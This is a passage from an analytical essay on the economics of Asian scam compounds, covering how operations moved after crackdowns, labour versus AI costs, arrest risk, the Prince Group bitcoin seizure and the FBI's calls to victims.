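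Police in Dili, the capital of Timor-Leste (East Timor), arrested 110 foreigners in raids on suspected scam sites, according to Tatoli's *UNODC warns Timor-Leste vulnerable to expansion of global cybercrime networks* (2026). *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) reports that Sri Lankan police arrested more than 1,000 foreigners between January and May 2026. Authorities and researchers attribute this to Chinese syndicates leaving Cambodia and Myanmar. In October, Vietnamese police charged 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese citizen who had run romance scams from a rented hotel since June, using equipment and data from Cambodia. The police estimate that victims lost nearly $2 million.

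These moves are cheap. A Vietnamese investigator, Ngo Minh Hieu, told Le that a 15-person operation would cost less than $4,000 to start, because Chinese businesses on Telegram sell victim data, scripts and money-laundering services. The hotel group took about $22,000 for each person charged in roughly four months. At that rate, 15 people keeping half the money would cover the $4,000 in about three days, before wages. At that cost, almost any profitable scam is worth moving.

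Some of the spread would have happened without the raids. Euronews (2025) reports that Nigerian police were already arresting East and Southeast Asian suspects in late 2024, before the largest operations in Myanmar and Cambodia. Benedikt Hofmann of UNODC, quoted in Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*, called the expansion partly natural growth and partly a hedge against future crackdowns. Nobody has measured how much each contributed, so the new sites can't all be counted as displacement.

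Total losses don't yet show whether targeting the scammers' money and workforce reduces fraud either. UNODC estimates that scams cost people in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand between $88 billion and $114 billion in 2025, at least triple the figure for 2023, according to the South China Morning Post's *Asia-Pacific cyberscam victims lost up to US$114 billion last year* (2026). The earlier estimate of $18 billion to $37 billion, in UNODC (2024), covered only East and Southeast Asia, but adding two countries with small populations probably explains little of the increase. The 2026 estimate will be a better test, because Cambodia's crackdown only started in July 2025 and the raids in Myanmar came that October.

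### Can software replace the workers?

A raid on a scam compound raises the cost of labour, but the operator can switch to software if that becomes cheaper. If a conversation costs 50 cents with a trafficked worker and 60 cents with software, a raid that pushes the cost of the worker to $2 raises the operator's cost by only 10 cents per conversation. Raids therefore do less to reduce fraud as AI gets cheaper, though software cannot replace a bank account in the same way.

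So far there is little sign that operators have replaced their workers with AI. In July 2026 the UN migration agency reported a sharp rise in trafficking into scam centres, which employ as many as 300,000 people in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, according to The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026). In late October, Le found a Telegram advertisement offering a model $4,000 to $5,000 a month to work night shifts in Pakistan, in what appeared to be a job making video calls for romance scams. Operators would have little reason to pay that much if face-swapping software did the job as well. UNODC forecasts that gangs will adopt AI agents that find and manipulate victims with less supervision.

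AI can even increase the demand for workers while it still needs them. Suppose a chatbot lets each worker handle twice as many victims, and labour is the whole cost of the scam. The break-even rate halves, so in the saturation model attempts rise by a factor of 2^(1/b). Each worker now does twice as much, so the number of workers changes by a factor of

2^(1/b − 1)

The workforce grows by about 19% when b is 0.8 and shrinks by about 11% when b is 1.2. The compounds have used ChatGPT for translation and drafting, and this kind of help could therefore lead to more trafficking. Only software that does the whole job would reduce it.

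The crackdowns have both helped and harmed the people in the compounds. Thousands of workers in Cambodia were left on the street without money or papers. Mark Taylor, a consultant who used to work there for the US aid agency, told Le that the government had arrested forced labourers but left most of the owners alone, and that owners were now trying to rehire the stranded workers. Some Ugandans who had returned home from Southeast Asia fell into debt and took jobs with Chinese scam bosses in Madagascar. Paying for workers' tickets home and helping with their debts would prevent some fraud as well as suffering, because the bosses would lose trained staff.

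Analysts told Le that more people now apply for scam jobs voluntarily, some with CVs listing the markets they have targeted. The migration agency's account could also be true. It is harder to hold captives in small sites in hotels and flats than in a guarded compound, while raids bring existing victims to the attention of aid agencies and could raise their counts. If software eventually replaces the typists, recruiters will have less reason to trick people with fake job offers, but that won't free anyone a gang already holds.

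### The chance of being caught

Working across a border keeps the chance of punishment in Becker's model low. The gang in the Vietnamese hotel avoided hiring Vietnamese staff and targeting Vietnamese victims so that local police would not notice it. It gave up a whole country of potential victims to reduce its risk of arrest, so that risk does influence what gangs do.

The risk of being caught is still tiny. By one estimate, police catch fewer than 0.05% of the people behind romance-baiting. If capture would cost a lone fraudster the equivalent of $10 million, the expected penalty is at most $5,000, or 10 cents per contact for someone who contacts 50,000 people. If AI lets the same person contact 500,000 people without any extra risk of arrest, the expected penalty falls to 1 cent per contact.

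Raising the chance of capture tenfold, to one in 200, would put the expected penalty at $1 per contact in the first case. That would raise the furniture scam's break-even rate back to about one payer in 34, roughly where it was when a person typed every message. It would hardly affect an investment scam that brings in thousands of dollars from each victim. Arresting typists in a compound makes labour more expensive but doesn't raise the expected penalty, because the operator, who takes the profit, hasn't been at risk.

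The largest action against an alleged operator came in October 2025, when US prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, with running forced-labour scam compounds. They also moved to confiscate about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth some $15 billion. The company denied wrongdoing. In January 2026 Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China.

The sum is more than a third of the roughly $40 billion that UNODC, in the Euronews report, estimates scam centres make in profit each year. Most of the value came from the rise in the price of bitcoin, and other operators can't infer much about their own chances from one seizure. Still, the case shows a drawback of cryptocurrency for criminals. No bank could refuse the payments, but the public ledger recorded them, so investigators could trace the money years later. If an operator expects to lose a fifth of all savings this way,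 that operator's k is in effect a fifth lower.

### Calling the victim

Investigators can use the same records to find people who are still paying scammers. Since January 2024, the FBI has been identifying and phoning victims of cryptocurrency investment scams through Operation Level Up. By early 2025 it had contacted more than 4,300 people, about three-quarters of whom did not know they were being defrauded. The FBI estimated the savings at about $285 million, or $66,000 a person, a figure as hard to check as the Singapore police's similar estimate for their own direct interventions.

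These calls lower V, the takings per victim, but do not change the risk of arrest. Suppose a victim would have paid $100,000 in ten instalments and the call comes after the fourth. The victim keeps $60,000. If agents reach one victim in ten at that stage, the average V falls by 6% and the break-even rate rises by about 6%, which would make little difference to a gang. The calls protect the people they reach but do little to deter gangs. The $285 million is only about 5% of what Americans reported losing to this kind of fraud in 2024.

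Unlike raids, notification also needs no help from the government of the country where the gang works. Reaching more victims takes more agents and faster tracing, and AI could help with the tracing. Notification suits only scams that run for weeks and leave a public record of payments, so it can't help someone who loses $70 in a ten-minute chat. Agents also have to overcome the victim's suspicion, because anyone who gets an unexpected call from the FBI would be wise to hang up and ring the local field office.
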